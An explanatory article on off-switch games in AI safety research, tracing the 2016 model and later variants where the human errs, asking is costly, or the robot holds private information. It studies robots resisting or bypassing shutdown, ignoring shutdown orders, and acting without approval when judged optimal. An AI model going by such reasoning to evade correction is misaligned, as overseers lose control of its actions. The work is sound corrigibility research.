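# Off-switch games in which the human and the robot hold private information

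## The first off-switch game: a robot that lets a better-informed human decide (2016)

An off-switch game is a mathematical model of a human and a robot with an off switch. The robot can carry out an action it is considering, shut itself down, or wait for the human, who then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. AI researchers use these games to work out when a machine that pursues a goal has reason to leave a person in control of it, and when to bypass that person's control.

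In the first off-switch game, from 2016, the human knows everything the robot knows and more, so a robot that aims at what is good for her can always leave the decision to her. In models since 2024, the robot also has information that the human lacks, and in some of them the best plan for both players has the robot bypass the switch. These models all build on the 2016 game, whose central result can be proved in a few lines.

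### Why a machine might resist shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined that machines might come to think better than people do, and that people might keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". But Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off" unless its builders take special precautions. He explained why in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the Self-Aware Systems site. Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win any while unplugged, so if it picks whatever leads to the most wins, it will try to stay plugged in, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on is an *instrumental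 goal*, meaning one that is useful for achieving nearly any other goal.

Some commentators disagreed, arguing that a machine has no reason to resist unless someone programs self-preservation into it. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley formalized the worry in a theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. Thornley considers an agent with a button that would deactivate it, where the agent can prevent the press or cause it. He assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that they do not change with the set of available options, and that they depend only on the probabilities of what happens afterwards, so the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button in itself. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and one that prefers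 its prospects after a press will reliably press the button itself. A designer wants a machine that leaves the button to the person in charge, which rules out both behaviors.

One early proposal, by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, was to adjust the machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. The best they could get was a machine that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, instead changed the usual picture of a machine with a goal in two ways: the robot aims at whatever is good for the human, and it does not know for certain what that is.

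The template came from an earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In its game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, only the human knows what the reward depends on, and both start from the same probabilities about it. The robot learns about the human's desires without adopting them. For example, a robot that watches someone go to the kettle every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

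### The players, their choices and the payoff

Take a robot that looks after a garden and is about to cut down an old tree. The owner would be either glad or sorry to see the tree go. Write U for how much better or worse off she would be if the robot goes ahead, compared with nothing happening at all. She knows U and the robot does not. The game runs in this order:

1. Chance draws U from a probability distribution that both players know, and the human learns the result.
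2. The robot acts, shuts itself down, or waits. Acting covers every way of getting the thing done without giving the human a chance to stop it; disabling the switch is one of them.
3. If the robot has waited, the human chooses ON, and the robot does what it proposed, or OFF, and the tree stays up.

The payoffs are as follows.

| Robot's choice | If the human would choose OFF | If the human would choose ON |
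|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | U |
| act | U | U |
| shut down | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice makes a difference only in the first row. Setting the payoff of shutdown at zero is a convention that doesn't affect the result, since only the difference between the two outcomes matters. Each entry in the table is a *common payoff*, one number that both players try to make as large as possible on average. The robot therefore has no stake of its own in survival or in felling trees.

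The later models share the following vocabulary. The *state* is whatever about the world determines the payoff; in this game it is U. The *prior* is the probability distribution over states before either player observes anything. An *observation* is what one player privately sees before choosing. Here the human observes U and the robot observes nothing. A *policy* is a rule that gives a player's choice for each observation. The human's policy assigns ON or OFF to every possible value of U, while the robot's policy is just a choice of one of its three moves. A player's *best response* is the policy that gives the highest expected payoff against the other player's fixed policy.

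Step 1 in the list is a standard device called the Harsanyi transformation. The robot does not know the payoffs, so this is a game of incomplete information, which is awkward to analyse directly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) therefore adds a player called Nature, which draws the payoffs at random at the start and shows the result only to the human. Everyone knows the probabilities, so the robot's ignorance becomes ordinary uncertainty about a draw it has not seen.

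### Why waiting is best

The game is easiest to solve from the end. If the robot has waited, the human's best response is to choose ON when U is positive and OFF when U is negative. When U is zero, either choice is optimal. The payoff is then the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0).

Now go back a step, to the robot. It does not know U, but it knows how a rational human will choose, so it can average over the prior. Writing E for the average, or expected value, its options are worth:

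- wait: E[max(U, 0)]
- act: E[U]
- shut down: 0

Without the human, the best the robot can do is the better of the last two, max(E[U], 0). The result is that waiting is never worse:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Whatever value U takes, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0, and therefore at least the larger of the two.

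In the garden example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and shutting down yields 0. If the robot waits, the human says ON if she wants the tree gone, which yields +10, and OFF if she doesn't, which yields 0. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, three times that of acting on the robot's own best guess.

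Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone as the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of its other two moves, acting and shutting down. Waiting beats acting by the average loss that the human prevents by choosing OFF, here 0.4 × 10 = 4. It beats shutting down by the average gain that she allows by choosing ON, 0.6 × 10 = 6. The incentive is the smaller of the two, 4.

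Both quantities are above zero, and waiting is the only optimal move, exactly when the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. If the robot is sure that the action cannot do harm, waiting ties with acting, and if it is sure that the action cannot do good, waiting ties with shutting down. So against a rational human, the robot never gains by disabling the switch or by using it on itself, which rules out both of the behaviours in Thornley's theorem.

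Even a highly confident robot does better by letting the human decide, though by a smaller margin. The next table keeps the payoffs at +10 and −10 and varies the probability that the human wants the tree gone.

| Probability that U = +10 | Act | Shut down | Wait | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
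| 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At 99 per cent the robot should still wait, but waiting gains only a tenth of a point. A small penalty for using the human's time, or a few mistakes by her, would wipe out that gain. Later work on the model examined both possibilities.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted a robot's incentive to wait when its belief about U follows a normal distribution. The incentive grows as the standard deviation increases and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, waiting beats acting by about 0.8. Doubling the standard deviation raises that to about 4. The group drew the lesson for designers that a machine with an appropriate amount of doubt about its objective is safer than one that takes its objective as given.

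The robot's doubt about U gives it a reason to wait only if the human's choice depends on U. Suppose the switch goes off at random and lets the action through half the time, whatever the owner wants. Waiting is then worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the robot does better to act. In general, if a random switch lets the action through with probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This lies between the value of acting, E[U], and the value of shutting down, 0, so waiting can never beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues traced the indifference result of Soares and colleagues to a model that treats the human as a random event, which gives the robot nothing to learn from her.

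The same goes for a human who follows a fixed rule that ignores U. Suppose the owner would always press OFF. Waiting then yields 0 and acting yields 2, so the robot's best response is to act. Once the robot acts, she has no decision to make, so all her policies do equally well and always pressing OFF is also a best response. Each player is doing the best possible given the other's policy, but together they earn 2 when they could earn 6. The later literature therefore looks for an *optimal policy pair*, a human policy and a robot policy that together reach the highest possible expected payoff, rather than settling for mutual best responses. In the garden, the optimal pair is a human who chooses ON exactly when U is positive and a robot that waits.

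### The value of information

The inequality behind the result is much older than the game. It comes from decision theory, where it explains why it is better to know more before choosing. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents the argument as the statistician I. J. Good gave it in 1967. Someone can choose among several acts now or run a free experiment first. Waiting lets her pick the best act for each result, instead of one act for all of them. She could still pick the same act whatever the result, so the informed choice is worth at least as much on average. It is worth strictly more unless a single act is best for every result.

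Others made versions of this argument before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces them back through Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's textbook (1961) and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930.

In the off-switch game, the two acts are "the tree comes down" and "the tree stays", and the free experiment is to ask the human. The robot needs to learn only the sign of U, not its size, and her choice of ON or OFF reveals that sign. Although she makes the choice, the outcome is the same as if the robot had learned the sign and then chosen for itself.

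The robot learns from her answer by *Bayesian updating*, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the evidence in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. The robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that she wants the tree gone. A rational owner always chooses ON if she does and never if she doesn't, so the robot moves to 1 on seeing ON and to 0 on seeing OFF. With the lightning-struck switch, ON is equally likely in both states, so the robot stays at 0.6.

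Skyrms also has a picture of the theorem that fits the second table above. For that table, the graph plots the value of the best uninformed choice against the probability that U is +10. The value stays at zero up to a probability of 0.5, while shutting down is best, and then climbs steeply to 10. The value of waiting is the straight line that joins the two ends of this curve. Because the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upward, it lies below the straight line between its ends. The vertical distance between the two is the value of the information. This distance is largest, at 5, when the probability is 0.5 and the robot has no idea what the owner wants.

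Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions, and each has a counterpart in the game. First, running the experiment must not itself reduce the payoff, so neither must consulting the human. Second, the experiment must not spoil the thing being tested. Skyrms's example is a film comedian who lights his only match to make sure it is dry. In the garden, the robot must still be able to fell the tree, with the same result, after it has asked. Finally, the person who gets the evidence must use it well. In the off-switch game that person is the human rather than the decision-maker of Good's theorem, so the robot has to be sure that the human will use the evidence well.

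### What the human has to know

The first step of the derivation also assumes that the human knows U when she chooses, since only then is the payoff of waiting max(U, 0). She needs no help from the robot, and nothing it might have noticed could change her mind. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) write in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the 2016 game "crucially assumes that H knows everything that A does", where H is the human and A the AI assistant. In their terms, the robot's observations are *redundant*, meaning that they add no information about the state beyond what the human's observation already provides.

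This assumption may be close enough to true for a garden and its owner, but it fits badly with the machines that prompted the worry about shutdown. Garber and colleagues point out that a system powerful enough to be hard to shut down may also have more sensors and faster computation than the people in charge of it, and so may detect things they do not. If the robot has detected something about the tree that the owner has not, her choice of ON or OFF reflects the sign of her estimate of U, which may differ from the sign of U.

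Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in a footnote that a human and a robot may have different information about the world. They explained that even a robot that knew the human's preferences exactly would therefore need an off switch, because it might lack a key fact and choose an action the human knows to be disastrous. They left out the opposite case, in which the robot knows a key fact that the human doesn't.

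## Human error, asking costs and wrong models: the first result tested (2016 to 2025)

Waiting was the robot's best move in the 2016 game because the human knew U and always chose in line with it, and the robot lost nothing by asking. The proof also depended on the robot having the right probabilities and using them well. Between 2016 and 2025, researchers dropped the other assumptions one at a time but kept the first, so the human still knew everything the robot knew.

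### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with the driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

To cover the cases between the toddler and a perfectly rational adult, they modelled a *noisily rational* human, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She chooses ON with probability

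1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches zero, she becomes the rational human of the original theorem. As β grows without limit, her choice approaches a coin toss. With β = 10, she approves an action worth +10 about 73 per cent of the time, but an action worth +1 only about 52 per cent of the time.

If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

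σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is the rate at which the probability of ON rises with U, and a correction is a choice that overrules the robot's own best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if corrections happened at random. For a rational human, a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives 2.42 − 1.59 = 0.83, which is the advantage of about 0.8 mentioned earlier. If the human's choices depend less on U, the slope is flatter and the difference can be negative.

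A robot that is certain about U has nothing to gain from the human's answer, so any chance that she will make a mistake makes waiting worse than deciding for itself. If the robot is sure that felling the tree is worth +10, and she wrongly chooses OFF one time in a hundred, waiting yields 9.9 on average and acting yields 10.

The normal distribution and this error curve make the algebra easy, but real beliefs and mistakes need not follow them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* assumes neither. Its human picks the better option with some probability, which may depend on whether U is positive or negative, and otherwise picks the worse one. Formally, she is a rational player whose payoffs Nature sometimes flips. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this artificial, since it depicts a mistaken person as someone who tries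 to make herself worse off. That is a fair complaint about the interpretation, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because with only two options every mistake means picking the worse one.

Five numbers then settle what the robot should do: the probability p that U is positive, the average gain G when it is, the average loss L when U is negative, the probability f that the human refuses a good action, and the probability g that she allows a bad one. Waiting is worth p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)gL. It beats acting when

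(1 − p)(1 − g)L > p × f × G

The left side is the harm she prevents and the right side is the benefit she blocks. Waiting beats shutting down when p(1 − f)G > (1 − p)gL, that is, when the good she lets through outweighs the harm she lets through. (The paper's main theorem and its corollary both contain misprints; these conditions follow from the expected values in its proof.)

In the garden, let the owner err with probability e, whether U is +10 or −10. Waiting now yields

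0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting still yields 2, so the robot should wait only if e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it fells the tree without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the player less likely to be wrong should decide.

If the owner never refuses a good proposal, waiting is at least as good as acting, however many bad proposals she approves, because even if she approves everything, the robot still gets the 2 points it would get by acting. If she never approves a bad proposal but refuses a fraction f of the good ones, waiting yields 6 − 6f points, and the robot should bypass her only if she refuses more than two thirds of the good ones.

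A robot that bypasses an error-prone human on these grounds benefits her, provided that its probabilities are right. Smitha Milli and colleagues proved a more general version in 2017. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes their theorem as showing that a robot with correct beliefs about what the human wants never does worse on average by departing from the actions she recommends. On this view, the toddler's car behaves as it should.

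### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

If the robot is confident, very small human error rates are enough to end its deference. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from Russell in which an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that every value of U between −10 and 90 is equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

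This can happen even if Alice is not confused. Rob may mishear her over a bad line, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Neth doubts that designers could simply make Rob ignore these possibilities, because an assistant that never expects people to mislead it would do badly at many real tasks.

The theorem on the value of information still holds here, even though the robot declines to ask. The theorem covers someone who hears the evidence and then chooses freely, whereas a robot that defers must accept the answer. In the garden, suppose the owner errs with probability 0.45. Deferring is then worth 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. If the robot could hear her answer and then decide for itself, an OFF would still leave a probability of 0.55 that she wants the tree gone. The robot would therefore fell the tree whatever she said, and earn 2. Listening would neither lower nor raise its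 payoff, but the owner would lose control of the decision. The break-even point is again an error rate of 0.4, above which an OFF no longer changes what the robot would choose.

### When asking costs something

An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, tested how far the 2016 result depends on three assumptions: that the human makes no mistakes, that asking her is free, and that the game lasts one round. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the template for the 2016 game.)

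They imagine a household robot that asks its owner whether to shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a couch cushion. Listening to each proposal takes the owner's time and attention, and the robot has to stand idle until she answers. Suppose each question in the garden example subtracts c points. Waiting then yields 6 − c, which beats acting only if c is below 4. If the owner also errs with probability e, the robot should wait only if c + 10e is below 4. With an owner who errs one time in ten, c must be below 3.

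The next table shows how the limits shrink as the robot grows more confident. Each limit assumes that the other drawback is absent.

| Probability that U = +10 | Highest error rate at which waiting pays | Highest cost at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.1 |

When a robot already knows what the human wants, waiting can at best tie with another move. Benavoli and colleagues show that if communicating lowers the robot's payoff at all, the tie is broken and the robot never defers. They conclude that people who want to keep the off switch should not penalise the robot for asking.

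Repeating the game gives the robot another reason to stay on. In Freedman and Gleave's example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot would comply if there were only one round, but with 99 rounds left it does better to ignore the order and propose the other action.

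A small rule change fixes this by giving the human a third answer, "don't do that, but stay on". If she still chooses OFF, the robot can infer that it has nothing worthwhile to offer, so it has no reason to keep running. But the fix depends on her judging proposals correctly, and a plan that covers many rounds is hard to judge. Freedman and Gleave suggest that the robot propose only small, simple steps. It then has to ask at every step, however, and the burden of asking grows with the number of rounds.

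They defend the approach by arguing that its failures are often mild. In their examples, a robot that disobeys a shutdown order usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. They propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Few people would want an assistant that asks about every movement of its arm, and Gleave prefers one that asks when it is unsure. He adds that its uncertainty must be *calibrated*, meaning that things it considers 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time.

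### Robots with the wrong model

That condition matters a great deal. Suppose the garden robot believes with probability 0.99 that the owner wants the tree gone, when the correct figure is still 0.6, and she errs one time in twenty. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4, so it fells the tree. In fact acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5. The robot makes this mistake only because it is overconfident and she occasionally errs. If she never erred, even a 1 per cent doubt would have made it wait.

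Carey examined a worse mistake, in which a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the robot's payoff formula. The human privately knows a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either +2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases the robot has the faulty formula 2 + 52θ. It then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, either of which beats the safe action, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. The other cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the expected payoff is negative whatever policy the human follows.

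Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot assigns a payoff of 0 to obeying and at least 2 to carrying on. Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code obedience, so the robot must stop when told to. Now the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. This policy earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where she can stop it, it will take that route, and the expected payoff is negative again.

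Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown creates other problems. A large reward makes the working robot shut down as well, so nobody gains anything. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent, so the slightest benefit from avoiding the switch, such as a use for its parts, is enough to make it do so.

Milli and colleagues had proposed a safeguard against wrong models, in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and checks how well its model predicts the human's instructions. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey constructed a case that this check would miss. A programming error makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, and it always performs the bad one. Its predictions look perfect during the trial period, and afterwards it does harm at every step. If the good action is shutting down, the robot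 never shuts down.

Gleave answers that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that, as far as he knows, the researchers behind the 2016 game never claimed to have solved this problem. They listed wrong models among the questions for future work. Carey argues that an off switch is meant for when everything else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being right. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module with code simple enough to verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks the 2016 framework could probably accommodate this design, so his proposal adds to that approach rather than replacing it.

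The 2016 game was attractive because designers would not need to write down human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer anyway. Neth also argues that if human answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down as the preferences themselves. Neth borrows a scenario from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan, and slightly doubtful that people would report their preferences correctly, might go ahead without asking.

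Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants is more inclined to defer but produces less value for the human, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. So designers can't just make the robot as doubtful as possible, but they can make sure it keeps the doubt its evidence warrants. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot estimated a person's tastes from 30 imperfect comparisons between options. When the robot kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. It sometimes deferred when it used methods that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was.

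### A robot that has learned all it can

Even a robot with a sound model may eventually stop deferring. According to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a robot that is unsure of its goal does better to learn it by observing people than to let them shut it down. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer has a reason to defer.

This can happen quickly in the garden example. Suppose the robot overhears the owner talk about the tree, and each remark independently has a four in five chance of reflecting what she wants. The robot starts with odds of 3 to 2 that she wants the tree gone, and each remark in favour of felling multiplies the odds by 4. After three such remarks the odds are 96 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. From then on, the robot should wait only if her final answer is wrong about 1 per cent of the time or less. The robot in the 2016 game could not learn this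 way, because the human's use of the switch was its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that, with other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed to and then decide.

One reply is that the robot has stopped deferring because it no longer needs to. Among robots that started with a reasonable prior, interpreted the evidence correctly and cut down the tree, 96 out of 97 are doing what the owner wants. The objection then matters mainly when the robot has learned the wrong thing. Gleave gives the example of an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it concludes that she is reluctant to admit her plain tastes, whereas an AI that had kept some doubt might have believed her.

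A more modest defence is that deference is useful while the robot is still learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a babysitting robot with orders to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. A robot that takes its orders literally would push past her, while one that is trying to work out what she wants can treat the barricade as evidence. This defence suits systems that still know less than the people they serve, but it gives no assurance about what happens after they catch up.

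### A robot that would rather not know

The remaining assumptions concern the robot's own reasoning. The value-of-information theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected payoff and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that real AI systems may meet neither condition.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version, an agent starts from the worst possible result and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use the square of that probability. Suppose the garden robot does so and the owner errs with probability 0.3. Asking her can end at +10 (probability 0.42), at 0 (0.46) or at −10 (0.12). The robot values this at

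−10 + 10 × 0.88² + 10 × 0.42² ≈ −0.5

Shutting down is worth 0, so the robot shuts down without asking, although asking would be worth 3 on average. If it did hear her choose ON, it would revise its probability that she wants the tree gone to 0.78, value felling at about +2, and act on her answer. It still prefers not to hear the answer, because the answer might be wrong. Agents that work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one can also turn down free information.

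Designers could avoid such decision rules, but Neth replies that many people care about risk and ambiguity, and may want machines that act for them to do the same. Even a system with a standard decision rule could have reason to refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced system would have reason to suspect that its own updating might go wrong. Even a slight suspicion of this kind makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

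These worries have little force in the 2016 game as long as the human makes no mistakes. Waiting is then at least as good as either alternative for every value of U, not just on average, so the robot can prefer it whatever its attitude to risk and without knowing exact probabilities. It doesn't even have to update its beliefs if the switch carries out the human's choice automatically. Once she can err, waiting leaves the robot worse off for some values of U, and its attitude to risk starts to matter. The cautious robot above stops asking at an error rate of about 0.26, whereas one that maximises expected payoff would continue up to 0.4.

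## The 2024 model: private information on both sides

In all the games so far, the human knew everything the robot knew. In 2024 Garber and colleagues, including Stuart Russell from the 2016 team, dropped that assumption. In their *partially observable off-switch game* (PO-OSG), each player privately observes something that may be relevant to the payoff, and neither necessarily knows the payoff in full. In the garden example, the owner may know how fond she is of the old tree, while the robot's sensors have found that the trunk is hollow.

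Garber and colleagues studied how a robot's willingness to accept correction depends on what the human and the robot each know. Carey and Everitt had already allowed for partial observation in 2023, but they studied the effect of the algorithm that produced the robot.

### The parts of the game

A PO-OSG has four parts:

- a set of states S, which can now cover both the health of the tree and the owner's feelings about it;
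- a prior over those states;
- an *observation structure*, which lists what the human might see and what the robot might see, and gives the probability of each pair of observations in each state;
- two payoffs for each state, u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not.

The observation structure assigns probabilities to pairs of observations because the two may be related. For example, if the owner and the robot both read the same unreliable moisture gauge, they may both be wrong about the tree, but each knows exactly what the other has seen. If they had separate gauges, they would have to guess each other's readings.

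Chance draws the state and then an observation for each player. Each player sees only their own observation. Play then proceeds as in the 2016 game: the robot acts, waits or shuts itself down, and if it waits, the human chooses ON or OFF. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not. The 2016 game is the special case in which the human observes the whole state, the robot observes nothing and u_o is zero.

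The separate payoff u_o matters when doing nothing has consequences of its own. If felling a rotten tree costs the owner 2 points and leaving it to fall on her roof costs 12, both payoffs are negative, but felling is better by 10. As in the 2016 game, only this difference matters. For any pair of policies, the expected payoff is

E[u_o(S)] + Σ P(h, r) × E[u_a(S) − u_o(S) | h, r]

where h is what the human sees, r is what the robot sees, and the sum runs over the combinations in which the action goes ahead. Those combinations are the *acted set*. The first term is the same whatever the players do, so one can set u_o to zero and write the game as a table, with a row for each human observation and a column for each robot observation. The players' problem is then to choose which cells of the table to act in.

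### What the model assumes

The players have a common payoff, as in the 2016 game. Asking doesn't lower the payoff, because u_a is the same whether the robot acts alone or with the human's approval. The game lasts one round. The model therefore leaves out the penalties and repeated proposals that Freedman and Gleave studied. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) calls the PO-OSG "the most general variant of the off-switch game". That is fair with respect to information, but the model is no more general than the original in its treatment of penalties and repetition.

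Both players know the prior, the observation probabilities and the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them, and so on. It is as if the two agreed on a pair of policies, then went into separate rooms to make their observations. Garber and colleagues study optimal policy pairs, so the human in their main results makes no mistakes given what she knows.

In the basic model the robot can ask for the human's decision or not ask, but it can't send her a message. This is realistic when the robot's information is hard to pass on, though it may seem artificial otherwise. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose cameras and force sensors detect a collapsing shelf bracket, while the floor operator overseeing it cannot read the sensor data. Garber and colleagues add messages in a later version of their game.

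Finally, the sets of states and observations are finite, mostly for convenience. Garber and colleagues report that most of their proofs also work for infinite sets, but one theorem, which compares information structures, relies on an earlier result that covers only the finite case.

### The File Deletion Game

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant, which plays the robot's part. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code to delete them. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which is compatible only with version 1.0, or modern code, which is compatible only with version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can run the code immediately, discard it, or ask her whether to run it.

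These are the payoffs from running the code. Not running it yields 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Compatible code works, and runs faster on version 2.0. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code fails on version 2.0 without doing much harm. The version and the code type are independent, and each combination of the two has a probability of one quarter.

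Suppose first that the assistant always asks. The human knows her version but learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she chooses OFF. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she chooses ON. She has version 2.0 half the time, so the expected payoff is 1.

To find the best pair of policies, take each of the human's four possible policies in turn and work out the assistant's best response. Suppose she chooses ON only on version 2.0. An assistant with legacy code then has these options:

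- act: (3 − 1)/2 = 1
- wait: (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5
- shut down: 0

It should run the code without asking. With modern code, the options are:

- act: (−5 + 5)/2 = 0
- wait: (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5
- shut down: 0

Now it should ask. The two code types are equally likely, so this pair of policies has an expected payoff of (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4. The same calculation for the other three human policies completes the table.

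| Human chooses ON | Best response to legacy code | Best response to modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| on both versions | act or wait | any move | 1/2 |
| only on version 2.0 | act | wait | 7/4 |
| only on version 1.0 | wait | act or shut down | 3/4 |
| never | act | any move | 1/2 |

The pair in the second row is the only optimal one, because every other human policy yields less and the assistant has a single best response to each type of code. Randomising doesn't improve on it. So the assistant should run legacy code without giving the human a chance to stop it, even though she is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty and the two of them want the same thing. In the 2016 game, those three conditions guaranteed that waiting was at least as good as any other move.

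One time in four, the assistant bypasses her and runs legacy code on a computer with version 2.0, which loses a point. She would have prevented this if she had known what it was about to do. But one time in four it runs legacy code on version 1.0 and gains 3 points. An assistant that always asked would never gain those 3 points, because a human with version 1.0 can't risk saying yes.

A designer who disliked this could forbid the assistant to act without approval. The next table compares the best results under different rules.

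| Rule for the assistant | Legacy code | Modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| it must decide everything itself | act | act or shut down | 1/2 |
| it must always ask | wait | wait | 1 |
| it may ask or shut down | shut down | wait | 5/4 |
| it may make any move | act | wait | 7/4 |

Forbidding the assistant to act without approval lowers the payoff by half a point. Forcing it to ask every time lowers the payoff by a further quarter of a point, because it can no longer discard legacy code that a human with version 2.0 would approve by mistake.

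The result also depends on legacy code doing little harm when it fails. If running it on version 2.0 lost more than 3 points instead of 1, the risk would not be worth taking, and the assistant should shut down on seeing legacy code but still ask about modern code.

Garber and colleagues argue that it is useful to know when a machine has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. This is their reply to the possible objection that none of this is a safety problem, since the optimal pair is by definition the one that does best for the human. They add that the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. Suppose she also dislikes having code run on her computer without her permission, and the table omits this. The optimal assistant runs code without permission half the time, so if each unapproved run bothers her by more than 1 point, she is better off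 with an assistant that may only ask or shut down.

### What the human learns from being asked

In the optimal pair, the assistant asks only about modern code. When it asks, a human who knows its policy therefore raises her probability that the code is modern from one half to one. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as a form of *implicit communication* that can give the human one bit of information about what the robot saw.

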